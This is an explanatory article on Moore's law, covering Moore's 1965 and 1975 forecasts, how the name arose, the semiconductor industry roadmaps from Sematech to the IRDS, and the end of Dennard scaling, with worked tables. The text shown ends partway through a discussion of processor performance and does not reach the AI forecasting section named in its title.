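# Moore's law: its origin, the industry roadmaps, the debate over its end, and its use in forecasting AI

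## What did Gordon Moore predict, and how did it become a "law"?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. In 1965, Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California and later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, put the rate at one doubling a year. In 1975 he revised it to one every two years. Chipmakers later planned around his forecast, and people trying to forecast artificial intelligence have since taken it as a model. People also use the name loosely for changes in chip speed, power use and the cost of each transistor, which are separate quantities with separate histories.

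A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a digital chip consists mostly of transistors. Until the 1960s, manufacturers made transistors, resistors and other components one by one, and somebody else wired them together. In an integrated circuit, or chip, the manufacturer forms all the components together on a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers make many chips on one round slice of silicon, called a wafer. Some of the chips don't work because a flaw in the material has spoiled a component, and the share that do work is called the yield.

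Anything that grows by a constant percentage each year has a constant doubling time. Such growth curves upward on an ordinary graph but forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by a fixed number, such as two or ten. A straight line is easy to extend into the future, which is how Moore made his prediction.

### The 1965 article

Moore's forecast appeared in April 1965 in the trade magazine *Electronics*, which had asked him to look ten years ahead. According to *1965*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of the chip, the article grew out of an internal Fairchild paper, "The Future of Integrated Electronics", written to encourage Fairchild's customers to put the most advanced chips into their new computers. So the forecast began partly as a sales argument. Military designers already used chips wherever weight and reliability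 mattered, but most other buyers could still get the same functions from separate components, and Moore had to show them that chips would be cheaper.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) started from the cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip lowers this cost, because the silicon and the package cost about as much as before and that cost is spread over more components. But each added component can also fail, and one bad component can spoil the whole chip. Past a certain number of components, the falling yield outweighs the saving, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

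Better manufacturing lowers the whole curve and moves its bottom to the right. A toy formula shows why. (It is an illustration; Moore drew curves and gave no equation.) Suppose that a chip costs C to make however many components, n, it holds, and that each component has a one-in-k chance of being faulty. The chance that all n work is then close to e^(−n/k), and the cost per component on a working chip is

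C / (n · e^(−n/k)).

The logarithm of this cost is ln C − ln n + n/k. Its slope, −1/n + 1/k, is zero when n = k, so this cost is lowest when the chip has k components. With C set at $10, the costs are as follows.

| Components on the chip (n) | Cost per component when 1 in 50 is faulty | Cost per component when 1 in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.66 | $0.51 |
| 50 | $0.54 | $0.33 |
| 100 | $0.74 | $0.27 |
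| 200 | $2.73 | $0.37 |

Halving the fault rate doubles the cheapest size and halves the lowest cost. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* points out that Harry Knowles of the electrical company Westinghouse had combined the same two ingredients, a yield curve and a curve of cost at perfect yield, in a paper published before Moore's 1965 article.

Moore wrote that packaging a chip cost far more than the silicon inside it, so firms had little reason to raise their yields. He saw no physical barrier to a yield of 100%, only engineering work that companies would do once it was profitable. Much of his forecast depends on this belief. If yield depends on effort and money, the bottom of the U will keep moving as long as buyers want bigger chips.

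Moore expected the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to rise from about 50 in 1965 to about 1,000 by 1970, and that cost to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level. If the chip's cost stayed the same, twenty times as many components would cut the cost of each to a twentieth, so his estimate allows for the chip itself to become twice as expensive.

Moore made his prediction for 1975 by extending a straight line. He had plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component in successive years, and on a logarithmic scale the points fell close to a line that doubled every year. The line is easiest to follow from 1959, when Fairchild's first planar transistor (one made in the flat surface of the silicon) counts as a single component, or 2^0. Six doublings later, in 1965, the line reaches 2^6, or 64, a little above the 50 to 60 components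 of the best chip Moore knew. Ten more doublings give 2^16, or 65,536, in 1975, which is the source of the article's famous figure of 65,000 components on one chip.

The numbers in the article do not all fall on that line. Growth from 50 components to 1,000 in five years means doubling about every 14 months, and growth from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five means doubling about every 10 months. Moore rounded freely. He expected the rate to hold "if not to increase" over the short term and called it "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

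Moore's forecast also did not require smaller transistors. Manufacturers could already place good transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. At that spacing, the 65,000 components he predicted would fit in about a quarter of a square inch if the wiring between them took up no extra room, and engineers at Fairchild and elsewhere were already experimenting with stacked layers of wiring. The hard part was making a piece of silicon that large without a fatal flaw. Moore conceded that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller chips in separate packages.

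The Chip Letter recounts that Knowles had gone further at a 1964 conference in New York, predicting 250,000 logic gates (small circuits of several components each) on a single wafer by 1974. Moore was in the audience and thought the figure ridiculous, because Fairchild was then struggling to get more than a handful of gates onto a one-inch wafer. Within a year, Moore's own data led him to a number he might have laughed at before. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, though, because Knowles was talking about a whole wafer and Moore about one chip cut from it.

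### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, the annual doubling had held up well enough for Moore, by then at Intel, to ask what had caused it. At one doubling a year, the total increase since the single transistor of 1959 comes to about 65,000-fold. Moore (1975) split this increase into factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, which he presented at a conference of electronics engineers.

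The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area. Circuit lines had also become finer, from about 25 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Lines five times finer allow roughly 25 times as many components in the same area, and the trend Moore fitted to the widths of the lines and the gaps between them gave a factor of 32. Together, larger chips and finer lines explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness": designers had reduced the silicon area needed to isolate components from one another and connect them.

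| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness, the largest of the three factors, is also the least certain. Moore measured area and line width on real chips, but he calculated cleverness by dividing the growth that annual doubling called for by the other two factors. If the real chips of 1975 fell one doubling short of that growth, cleverness contributed a factor of 50 rather than 100, which would still be the largest of the three.

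The decomposition mattered because Moore expected the factors to behave differently. He saw no reason for chip area to stop growing, since the defects that limited it were not fundamental and firms could keep reducing them as long as doing so was profitable. He thought lines could shrink to a micrometer or less before any basic problem arose, which would bring at least as large a gain as the previous fifteen years had. But he expected gains from cleverness to be limited, because once a chip has no wasted space, designers cannot remove any more. His example was a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores information as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. It needs no contacts to the components inside the array, so the electrodes can sit as close together as the manufacturing process allows. Beyond that, he thought, cleverness might yield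 another factor of four at most.

Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain over the 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore was a little more cautious, estimating that by the end of the decade the slope "might approximate a doubling every two years, rather than every year". The popular 18-month version is not his, and he later denied having said it. He still expected chips with several million components within ten years. Doubling every two years from 65,000 components gives about two million by 1985, and the few years of faster growth he still allowed for would make up the rest.

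Moore's 1975 argument was a better kind than his 1965 one, which extended a line because it was straight. In 1975 he identified a cause of the trend that was about to run out and worked out how its loss would change the slope.

In 1965 Moore had plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he instead plotted the component counts of the most complex chips on the market, and he did not remark on the change. Those chips may not have the cheapest number of components, because a firm can sell a larger chip if customers will pay for it, or may lack a design that uses all the components it could cheaply make. From 1975 onwards the "law" was mainly about the largest chips, and most retellings left out the U-shaped cost curve.

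### How good were the forecasts?

The 1965 forecast's headline number proved very accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) reports Moore's own assessment that the decade brought nine doublings, where he had predicted ten. He was therefore off by a factor of two in a predicted rise of about a thousandfold, and the actual rate was a doubling about every 13 months. In recollections quoted by The Chip Letter, Moore called the forecast a "lucky extrapolation" and said he had only wanted to get across that the technology had a future.

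Moore had little evidence for the line, however. According to the trade publication EEJournal, he had five data points, and the last was a chip that Fairchild was still developing. As a laboratory director, he knew what his engineers would have ready in a year or two, and he could use that knowledge to plot the unreleased chip alongside existing ones. His forecast therefore relied partly on inside knowledge.

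A more awkward feature of the 1975 graph is that it shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, although the industry made plenty in those years. It shows only a few from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s. Moore explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from the missing years whose complexity came near the potential limit, because factories could make bigger chips than anyone knew how to use. The graph is defensible as a picture of what factories could do, but it is a weak test of the law because chips far below the line were left out rather than counted as misses. A graph of the most complex chips actually on sale each year would have dipped below the line in those years.

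Moore's second forecast had the right slope, but partly for the wrong reason. Its data point for 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory of 16,384 bits, and Moore expected such memories to provide the last gains from cleverness over the next few years. But natural background radiation disturbed the small packets of charge in these chips, and they never became the standard memory that Intel and others had expected. The gains from cleverness therefore ended almost at once, growth slowed several years earlier than Moore expected, and chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than his curve predicted.

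The new rate turned out to be close to two years. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimeter in DRAM, the standard memory chip of computers, doubled about every 26 months. Chip area also grew, so the number of transistors per chip rose faster. Moore was about right on the doubling time, but the transistor counts he predicted were too high. Most later accounts mention only the doubling time.

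### Who called it a law?

The 1965 article does not call the trend a law. By 1975 Moore was calling it "the annual doubling law". He later credited his friend Carver Mead, an electronics researcher at the California Institute of Technology, with coining "Moore's law", and most accounts repeat this.

Mead was certainly in a position to do it. He had consulted for Fairchild since about 1960, usually talking with Moore before the rest of the staff arrived. In *Q&A*, an interview with Courtland for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he recalled that Moore gave him copies of the plot long before it appeared in print. Around 1967 Moore asked him how small a transistor could get. Mead worked on the answer for several years and concluded that transistors could get much smaller than his colleagues believed. He told Fairbairn (2009), in *Carver Mead Oral History*, that from 1968 he was on "a crusade" to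 persuade engineers of this, and that he always showed them Moore's plot. By his account the two men divided the work, with Moore arguing that economics pushed the industry towards more complex chips and Mead arguing that physics allowed them.

Mead is less sure than those who credit him that he coined the term "Moore's law". Caltech's *Media*, a list of press coverage of Mead, quotes an article on the term's "murky origins" in which he could not say whether he or a man named Waller came up with it. This is probably Larry Waller, a journalist who helped write a 1981 magazine feature on Mead's chip-design methods. Mead said the phrase "sort of bubbled up in the discussion", then came out in the article and stuck.

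The date is also unclear. One of the articles that Caltech lists dates the term to around 1975, while Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates it to the early 1970s without giving evidence. A colleague of Moore's remembered hearing it at Fairchild in the 1960s. Goncharoff (2015), in *Moore's Law*, a query to a mailing list of word historians, points out that a 1976 paper Mead co-wrote for the US military's research agency refers several times to Moore and his work but never uses the term. This is only slight evidence against the early dates, because a formal paper might avoid a nickname.

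In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer traces the first printed use of "Moore's law" to a March 1977 article in the magazine *Interface Age* by Lester Hogan, who had taken over Fairchild after Moore left. Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, used the phrase in the journal *Science* that same month, and Goncharoff reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary* takes its earliest citation from Noyce's article. Because the two executives used the phrase in print in the same month, they had most likely both heard it in conversation. It probably spread by word of mouth in the mid-1970s, with Mead as its probable source.

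Noyce did the most to spread it. He wrote about chips again that September in *Scientific American*, for a public that was just discovering the microprocessor. Although the curve was already bending, he told readers that there had been no significant departure from Moore's law. For *Science*, he had reused Moore's 1975 graph without adding any newer chips. He had also changed its label from "complex integrated circuits", a selected group, to "circuit complexity", as if it covered chips in general. Readers who did not know about the missing years saw an unbroken line running back to 1959, presented as a law.

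Mead had to explain, especially in the early days, that Moore's law was not a law of physics. He told Courtland that it was a law about people, because making the next chip takes an enormous effort from a great many engineers, who will make that effort only if they believe it will succeed.

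## Did the industry's roadmaps make the prediction come true?

Mead's remark that engineers make the effort only if they believe it will succeed also applies to companies. To produce a new generation of chips, a chipmaker needs machines, chemicals and silicon from other firms, and it competes with rivals working on the same thing. If it expects all of them to be ready in 1998, it has to be ready in 1998 too, because it would lose customers to its rivals if it were later and lack the tools if it were earlier. When enough companies share this expectation and spend money on it, the chips appear in 1998. In this sense people call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

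The economist Kenneth Flamm argues in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) that the schedule was probably not the most profitable one for a firm whose rivals moved at a different speed. Firms kept to it because they believed their rivals would. A shared forecast can determine when a new chip is released, provided the chip is physically possible and customers want it.

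Rivalry would make firms hurry even without a forecast. But a common date matters because a production line needs many new technologies at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a line needs 30 new tools and materials from separate suppliers, and that each has a 95% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all 30 are ready is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If each supplier's chance rises to 99%, the chance that all are ready rises to 74%. Anything that makes suppliers slightly more punctual is therefore very valuable to the chipmaker.

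### Targets before the roadmaps

Moore first used his forecast as a target inside his own companies. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law as a management tool and used it to push engineers at Fairchild and Intel to innovate, to sell the companies' chips and to outcompete other firms. Looking back, Moore himself did not think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 version. Both accounts could be true, since a target at one or two companies is not a plan for an industry. Flamm thinks the wider industry did come to plan by the law, with companies through the 1980s setting their technical schedules by something close to Moore's prediction.

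His best example is DRAM, where the whole market came to expect new generations at regular intervals. But Japanese firms kept to that schedule by following their own rule that each new generation should hold four times as much memory as the last and arrive three years later. Japan's government had helped them catch up by paying about 40% of the cost of a joint research program for Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi from 1976 to 1979. The program greatly improved their manufacturing.

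The program's effect showed in the 64K generation, chips that stored about 64,000 bits. Most American firms tried to include new techniques that they would need for the following generation, and were delayed. Japanese firms enlarged their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of most American competitors. Only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by redesigning their chips at great expense. In earlier years, American delays would have postponed the whole generation, because no one else could have supplied the market. Now a late firm faced rivals whose costs had already fallen with large-scale production, and being too ambitious about new techniques could make a firm late.

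This episode supports the view that international competition set the pace, whether or not anyone believed in Moore's law. Competition explains the 1980s well, but it explains less about why the interval was three years rather than two or four. The Japanese rule probably accounts for some of the influence on that interval that others credit to Moore.

Quadrupling every three years is the same as doubling every 18 months. According to Lécuyer's history, Intel adopted this pace in 1983. This pace is the main source of the popular 18-month version of Moore's law. Flamm notes that 18 months is also the midpoint between Moore's two forecasts of 12 and 24 months. The Intel executive David House is usually credited with another 18-month figure, which was for chip performance and so accounted for both more transistors and faster ones.

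The 18-month doubling time is for bits per chip and the 26-month one is for DRAM transistors per square millimeter, so the two figures are consistent. By Flamm's figures, a new DRAM generation held four times as many bits on a chip about 1.4 times as large. Density therefore rose by a factor of 4/1.4, or 2.9, in three years, so it doubled about every 24 months. Larger chips accounted for about a quarter of the growth in bits per chip, measured on a logarithmic scale.

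### Sematech and the first roadmap

American chipmakers responded to Japan by forming their own consortium, Sematech, to improve their manufacturing. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of US chipmaking threatened national security. The government agreed to pay half of Sematech's $200 million annual budget. Robert Noyce was its first chief executive. Sematech admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it rejected an application from Japan's NEC, which had a factory in the United States.

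Planning began before Sematech had a building. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes workshops from June 1987 to March 1988 at which about 20 planners from the future member companies listed what US firms needed to become competitive by the early 1990s. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee brought nearly 100 people together to ask whether the industry could get one generation ahead of the expected schedule by 2000. The group concluded that it could and called its plan MicroTech 2000. Many in the industry agreed that the goal was technically feasible but doubted that the extra speed would pay.

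The committee was due to close in 1992, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, to continue the work. Moore chaired the association's technology committee. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) credits him with the idea of an industry roadmap and describes the mood as a fight for survival. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, and agreed on what the industry would need up to 2007. Typical products lasted about three years, so the 15-year plan extended far beyond what any company's own planners considered. The plan was the first edition of the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS).

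### How a roadmap worked

In 1992 the organizers began with a single table of overall targets for each coming generation. The smallest feature on a chip was to shrink from 0.5 micrometers that year to 0.1 in 2007, and DRAM capacity was to grow from 16 million bits to 16 billion. A thousandfold increase in 15 years means quadrupling every three years, so the memory target extended the Japanese rule. The cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon was to fall from $4.00 to $3.50, even though each square centimeter would hold far more bits. With the chip sizes they assumed, and ignoring faulty chips, the processing cost per bit would fall about 150-fold.

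Working groups then turned the overall targets into requirements for their own technologies. The 11 groups in 1992 included one for lithography (printing circuit patterns with light) and one for the wiring between transistors. Planners also divided the cost target, giving lithography 35% of the cost of processing a wafer. The groups compared and revised their drafts, because finer printing was no use if nobody could make wires to match.

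Each group also judged whether anyone knew how to meet its numbers. In the later editions, a white table cell meant that manufacturers had a solution, yellow that researchers were pursuing one, and red that no one knew of any. A chapter of the 2001 edition, on the Semiconductor Industry Association's website (2018), invites researchers to propose new solutions for the red areas. The tables listed requirements without prescribing how to meet them.

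In 1997, chips with features of 250 nanometers (0.25 micrometers) were in production. Manufacturers had chosen their methods for 180 nanometers but not for 150. Researchers were still testing whether various methods worked at all for 130 nanometers, and many problems at 100 nanometers and below had no known solution. Companies paid for most of the nearer-term work, while universities and public funders could concentrate on the problems without known solutions. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the roadmap to set research priorities and that Sematech arranged its own programs to match it. The roadmap cost about $1 million a year to produce, far less than the spending it was meant to guide.

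One of those long-range problems concerned the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. A thin insulating film separates the gate from the silicon below. For decades manufacturers made this film of silicon dioxide and thinned it with each generation so that smaller gates could still control the current. But when the film is only a few atoms thick, electrons pass through it by quantum tunneling, and the transistor leaks current.

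The gate's control depends on κ/t, where t is the film's thickness and κ is its dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9, so a material with a κ of 20 gives the same control at about five times the thickness (20/3.9). Five nanometers of this material can therefore replace one nanometer of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker film.

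The 1997 roadmap identified this problem. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999) ranked the gate and its insulator as the most pressing difficulty in shrinking transistors to 100 nanometers and below, and named materials with a higher κ as the leading solution. Intel began selling chips with an insulator of this kind, based on the metal hafnium, in 2007.

So laboratories and suppliers had ten years' notice of a problem that no customer was yet paying them to solve. The roadmap was less exact about timing. Engineers made silicon dioxide last longer than expected by adding nitrogen to it, and the replacement came only with Intel's 45-nanometer generation. Intel would also have found the leakage in its own laboratories without the roadmap. Early notice plausibly led more people to look for a replacement, and to start sooner, but there is no way to test this.

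### The move to two-year generations

The best evidence that coordination changed the pace comes from the late 1990s. Each technology node, or generation of manufacturing, made features about 30% smaller and so halved the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5). New nodes had been arriving every three years. When Sematech reorganized in 1992 under a new chief executive, William Spencer, it set out to shorten the interval to two years.

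| Smallest feature | Date in the 1991 MicroTech 2000 plan | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometers | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometers | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometers (120 in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The planned dates do not all refer to the same stage of production, but the industry clearly beat the 1994 roadmap, first by one year, then by two, then by three. It ended up one year behind the 1991 plan, which many had thought too expensive.

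This counts against the simplest version of the self-fulfilling argument. If firms had just followed the roadmap's schedule, the 130-nanometer node would have arrived in 2004. Instead, they assumed their rivals also knew the published date, and raced to beat it. The organizers of the 1994 edition hadn't chosen the three-year pace with much conviction, either. According to Spencer and Seidel, many experts doubted that Moore's law (which they took to mean a quadrupling every three years) could last another 15 years, but nobody could agree on how it would slow down, so the organizers assumed that it wouldn't.

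Forecasts of a slowdown failed in the same way. The 1999 edition predicted a return to three-year intervals, but the 130-nanometer node arrived two years after the 180-nanometer node. Later editions repeated the prediction, and companies kept ignoring it for years. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, calls this a "technology treadmill". A firm that slows down gains no advantage over its rivals if they slow down too, and may lose heavily if they don't. The roadmaps could help companies speed up together, but gave them no reason to trust that their rivals would slow down.

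Sematech's plan was one of several changes in the mid-1990s. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were becoming strong competitors, and sales of personal computers were booming. Intel had fallen behind Japanese firms in manufacturing during the 1980s and was already catching up, which would have shortened its intervals anyway. Flamm grants that it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of announcing a faster schedule that suppliers believed. Because there was one acceleration and at least four possible causes, the dates alone are not enough to determine how much the roadmaps contributed. The acceleration's direct effect on prices was modest. Flamm's estimates imply that it accounts for between a twelfth and a sixth of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in those years.

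Much of the testimony in the roadmaps' favor comes from people who made them. Spencer ran Sematech and Seidel was its chief technical officer. Garcia based her account on interviews with four people from Sematech. Flamm, whose account is the most careful, was a US official who helped shape the policy of opening Sematech to foreign companies. They may still be right about what happened in the meetings, but they had reasons to think that the meetings mattered.

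Lécuyer focuses more on how the roadmaps served Intel than on how they served the industry. In his account, Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law widely and set up the roadmaps to get the whole supply chain working to Intel's timetable. The list of organizers partly supports this reading. Moore led the 1992 effort, and Paolo Gargini, also of Intel, headed the committee that set the overall targets in 1997. But Owen Williams of Motorola chaired the coordinating group in both 1994 and 1997, so Intel needed its competitors' cooperation. Lécuyer's reading is compatible with Flamm's, since a timetable can help a whole industry while helping one firm most.

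The historian Paul Ceruzzi takes a different view in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005). He points to how steadily chips improved through decades of economic and political change, and suggests that in this case the technology followed its own course and society adapted to it. Doubling was already under way in 1959, which no roadmap can explain, and this strongly supports his view. His argument is weaker on the rate, because silicon allowed components to keep shrinking but did not fix how fast. Doubling slowed in the 1970s for reasons Moore had partly foreseen, and new nodes came faster in the 1990s when companies decided to try to speed them up.

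### The research behind each doubling

If the technology had run on a course of its own, its progress should not have needed ever more people to keep it going. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested something close to this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated the growth rate of transistors per chip as the product of two quantities:

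growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

They took growth to be a constant 35% a year, which corresponds to doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and dozens of other chipmakers and equipment suppliers, then dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers. This "effective" number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by about 7% a year.

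The result depends heavily on which spending is counted. Chip companies also pay researchers to design new products, reduce power use and improve reliability. If this work took a growing share of the budget, the total increasingly overstates the cost of each doubling. The economists counted the spending in several other ways and found a large fall each time, though its size varied a good deal. Rival firms also duplicate one another's research, so some of the 18-fold increase may have paid for the same discoveries more than once. Spencer and Seidel saw less duplication as one of the main benefits of a roadmap.

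Another objection is that the economists measured output by percentage growth rather than by the number of transistors added. A doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip in 1971 and billions in 2014, so by the second measure each researcher achieved vastly more in 2014. But Moore's law is about percentage growth, so the economists' measure is the right one for working out what it took to keep the law going.

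Their figures do not prove that every doubling needed all the money that firms spent on it. Companies tend to spend more on research as their revenue grows, whether or not they need to. Even so, such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology advanced by itself. It also shows that the self-fulfilling prophecy required both belief and a market that grew fast enough to pay for the research. By Flamm's figures, chipmaking rose from 0.09% of US economic output in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997.

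### From a national roadmap to the IRDS

The roadmap became international within a few years. The best equipment and materials often came from abroad, so an American timetable that left out foreign firms could not coordinate everything a production line needed. US government funding for Sematech ended by agreement in 1996. The last edition of the NTRS appeared in 1997, and the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) replaced it in 1998. *2001 ITRS* (2001) lists its sponsors as Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

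By then nearly all the world's major chipmakers were agreeing on technical targets together, which in most industries would draw scrutiny from competition authorities. A 1984 US law had given registered research consortia partial protection from antitrust suits. Flamm warned in 2004 that governments might one day have to decide where cooperation ended and collusion began, particularly if the industry used its roadmap to agree on a slower pace. This did not become a practical problem because chipmakers were under pressure to keep up with their rivals.

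The rising cost of each generation did more to end the arrangement. By 2016 only four companies, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, still made the most advanced processors. Each could settle dates directly with its few key suppliers, and had less to gain from a public document that its rivals also read.

Histories of the ITRS give slightly different end dates because it wound down in stages. The final edition is dated 2015 but came out in 2016. That May, the engineers' association IEEE launched a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), under Gargini, who had also chaired the ITRS. Its planners start from what computers and their users will need and work back to the chips, whereas the older roadmaps started from the next, smaller transistor.

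## Has Moore's law ended?

Many people who disagree about whether Moore's law has ended are talking about different quantities. For about thirty years, a smaller transistor was also faster and cheaper and used less power, so it did little harm to call all these gains Moore's law. Since about 2004, the gains have no longer arrived together. Clock speeds have barely risen, and power per transistor falls more slowly than transistors shrink. Cost per transistor stopped falling for many chip buyers around 2012. Density still rises, but far more slowly than it used to.

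### Two early forecasts

Engineers predicted an end to the trend before it was called Moore's law. In *Physical problems and limits in computer logic*, Keyes (1969), of IBM, expected heat to stop the progress of computer logic. Over the preceding decades, circuits had become smaller and about a thousand times faster, but their voltages and currents had stayed much the same, so the same power was heating a much smaller space. According to the summary in IEEE Spectrum (1969), circuits could become only ten times faster.

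Judged by clock rate, Keyes was too pessimistic by about another factor of ten. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1969, ran at 36 megahertz, and Intel's processors approached 4,000 megahertz in 2004.

Mead's push for smaller transistors led to a more hopeful analysis in 1972. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead concluded that the insulating film under the gate would set the minimum size of a transistor, because a strong enough electric field breaks the film down. Current passing through a transistor that is switched off would set another limit. They also expected heat to restrict how fast some circuits could run or how tightly designers could pack them.

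Mead was right that transistors could still shrink a great deal. The film did become a serious obstacle, but because of tunneling rather than breakdown. Keyes was right that heat would end the rise in speed, but this happened later than he expected because engineers could still lower the voltage.

### Dennard scaling

Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who invented DRAM, worked out the effects of lowering voltages with his colleagues. According to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, both his group and Hoeneisen and Mead described scaling principles in 1972, but it was the IBM group's 1974 paper that caught the industry's attention. The paper, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), dealt with transistors of about 1 micrometer, at a time when IBM's memory chips had features no smaller than 5 micrometers.

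Dennard's rule is to reduce a transistor's voltage by the same factor as its dimensions. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) describes the consequences for one generation, in which lengths and voltages both shrink by a factor of 1.4.

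Each transistor then takes up 1/1.4², or about half, of its former area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 1/1.4, or about 0.7, of its former value. Switching the transistor moves a charge equal to its capacitance times the voltage, and this charge is now about half as large. The current that moves the charge falls only to 0.7, so switching takes 0.7 of the time and the clock can run 1.4 times faster.

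The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/1.4³, or 0.36. With 1.4 times as many switches per second, each transistor uses 0.36 × 1.4, or about half, of its former power. Twice as many transistors at half the power each give off the same heat per unit of area. As a formula,

power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage².

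The formula also gives the result when the voltage cannot fall.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed and the clock speed still rising, power per unit area doubles every generation, so it is about eight times as high after three generations.

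Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s because the rest of the computer needed it, and power densities rose. They kept rising even after voltages began to fall, partly because designers raised clock rates by more than the rule allowed.

The rule failed for good around 2005, when the supply voltage was close to one volt. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. At room temperature, cutting the leakage tenfold requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts, and by 80 to 100 in typical transistors.

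If the threshold is 0.40 volts and leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, one Dennard step lowers the threshold to 0.29 volts and makes each transistor leak about 14 times as much. The chip also now holds twice as many transistors. The 60-millivolt limit comes from the heat energy of the electrons, which depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. The chip-technology company Rambus therefore describes both voltages as no longer scalable. It quotes Intel's Mark Bohr, who acknowledged in a retrospective on Dennard's paper that the simple rules were no longer enough but expected new materials and transistor designs to continue the progress.

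Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. This is true of a chip whose transistors all switch at full speed, but transistor counts kept growing long after 2005 because designers limited the clock rate and left parts of the chip idle.

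### More cores instead of faster ones

With clock rates stuck, chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast, a result known as Amdahl's law. For a program that is 90% parallel, four cores give a speedup of 3.1 and sixteen give 6.4. No number of cores can give more than 10, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

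Heat also limits the cores. Power per area rises 1.4-fold per generation even at a constant clock rate (last column of the table), so a chip full of cores eventually cannot run them all at full speed. Researchers once projected that up to half of a chip might have to stay switched off by 2018. Flamm (2020) observes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that, in practice, personal computers under heavy load slow their cores down or leave some idle.

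Flamm measured the damage with the SPEC tests, a standard set of programs for comparing processors. On the integer tests, which include video compression and compiling code, Intel's desktop processors improved at these rates on a single task:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| 2000 to 2004 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 2005 to 2016 | 17% | 4.4 years |

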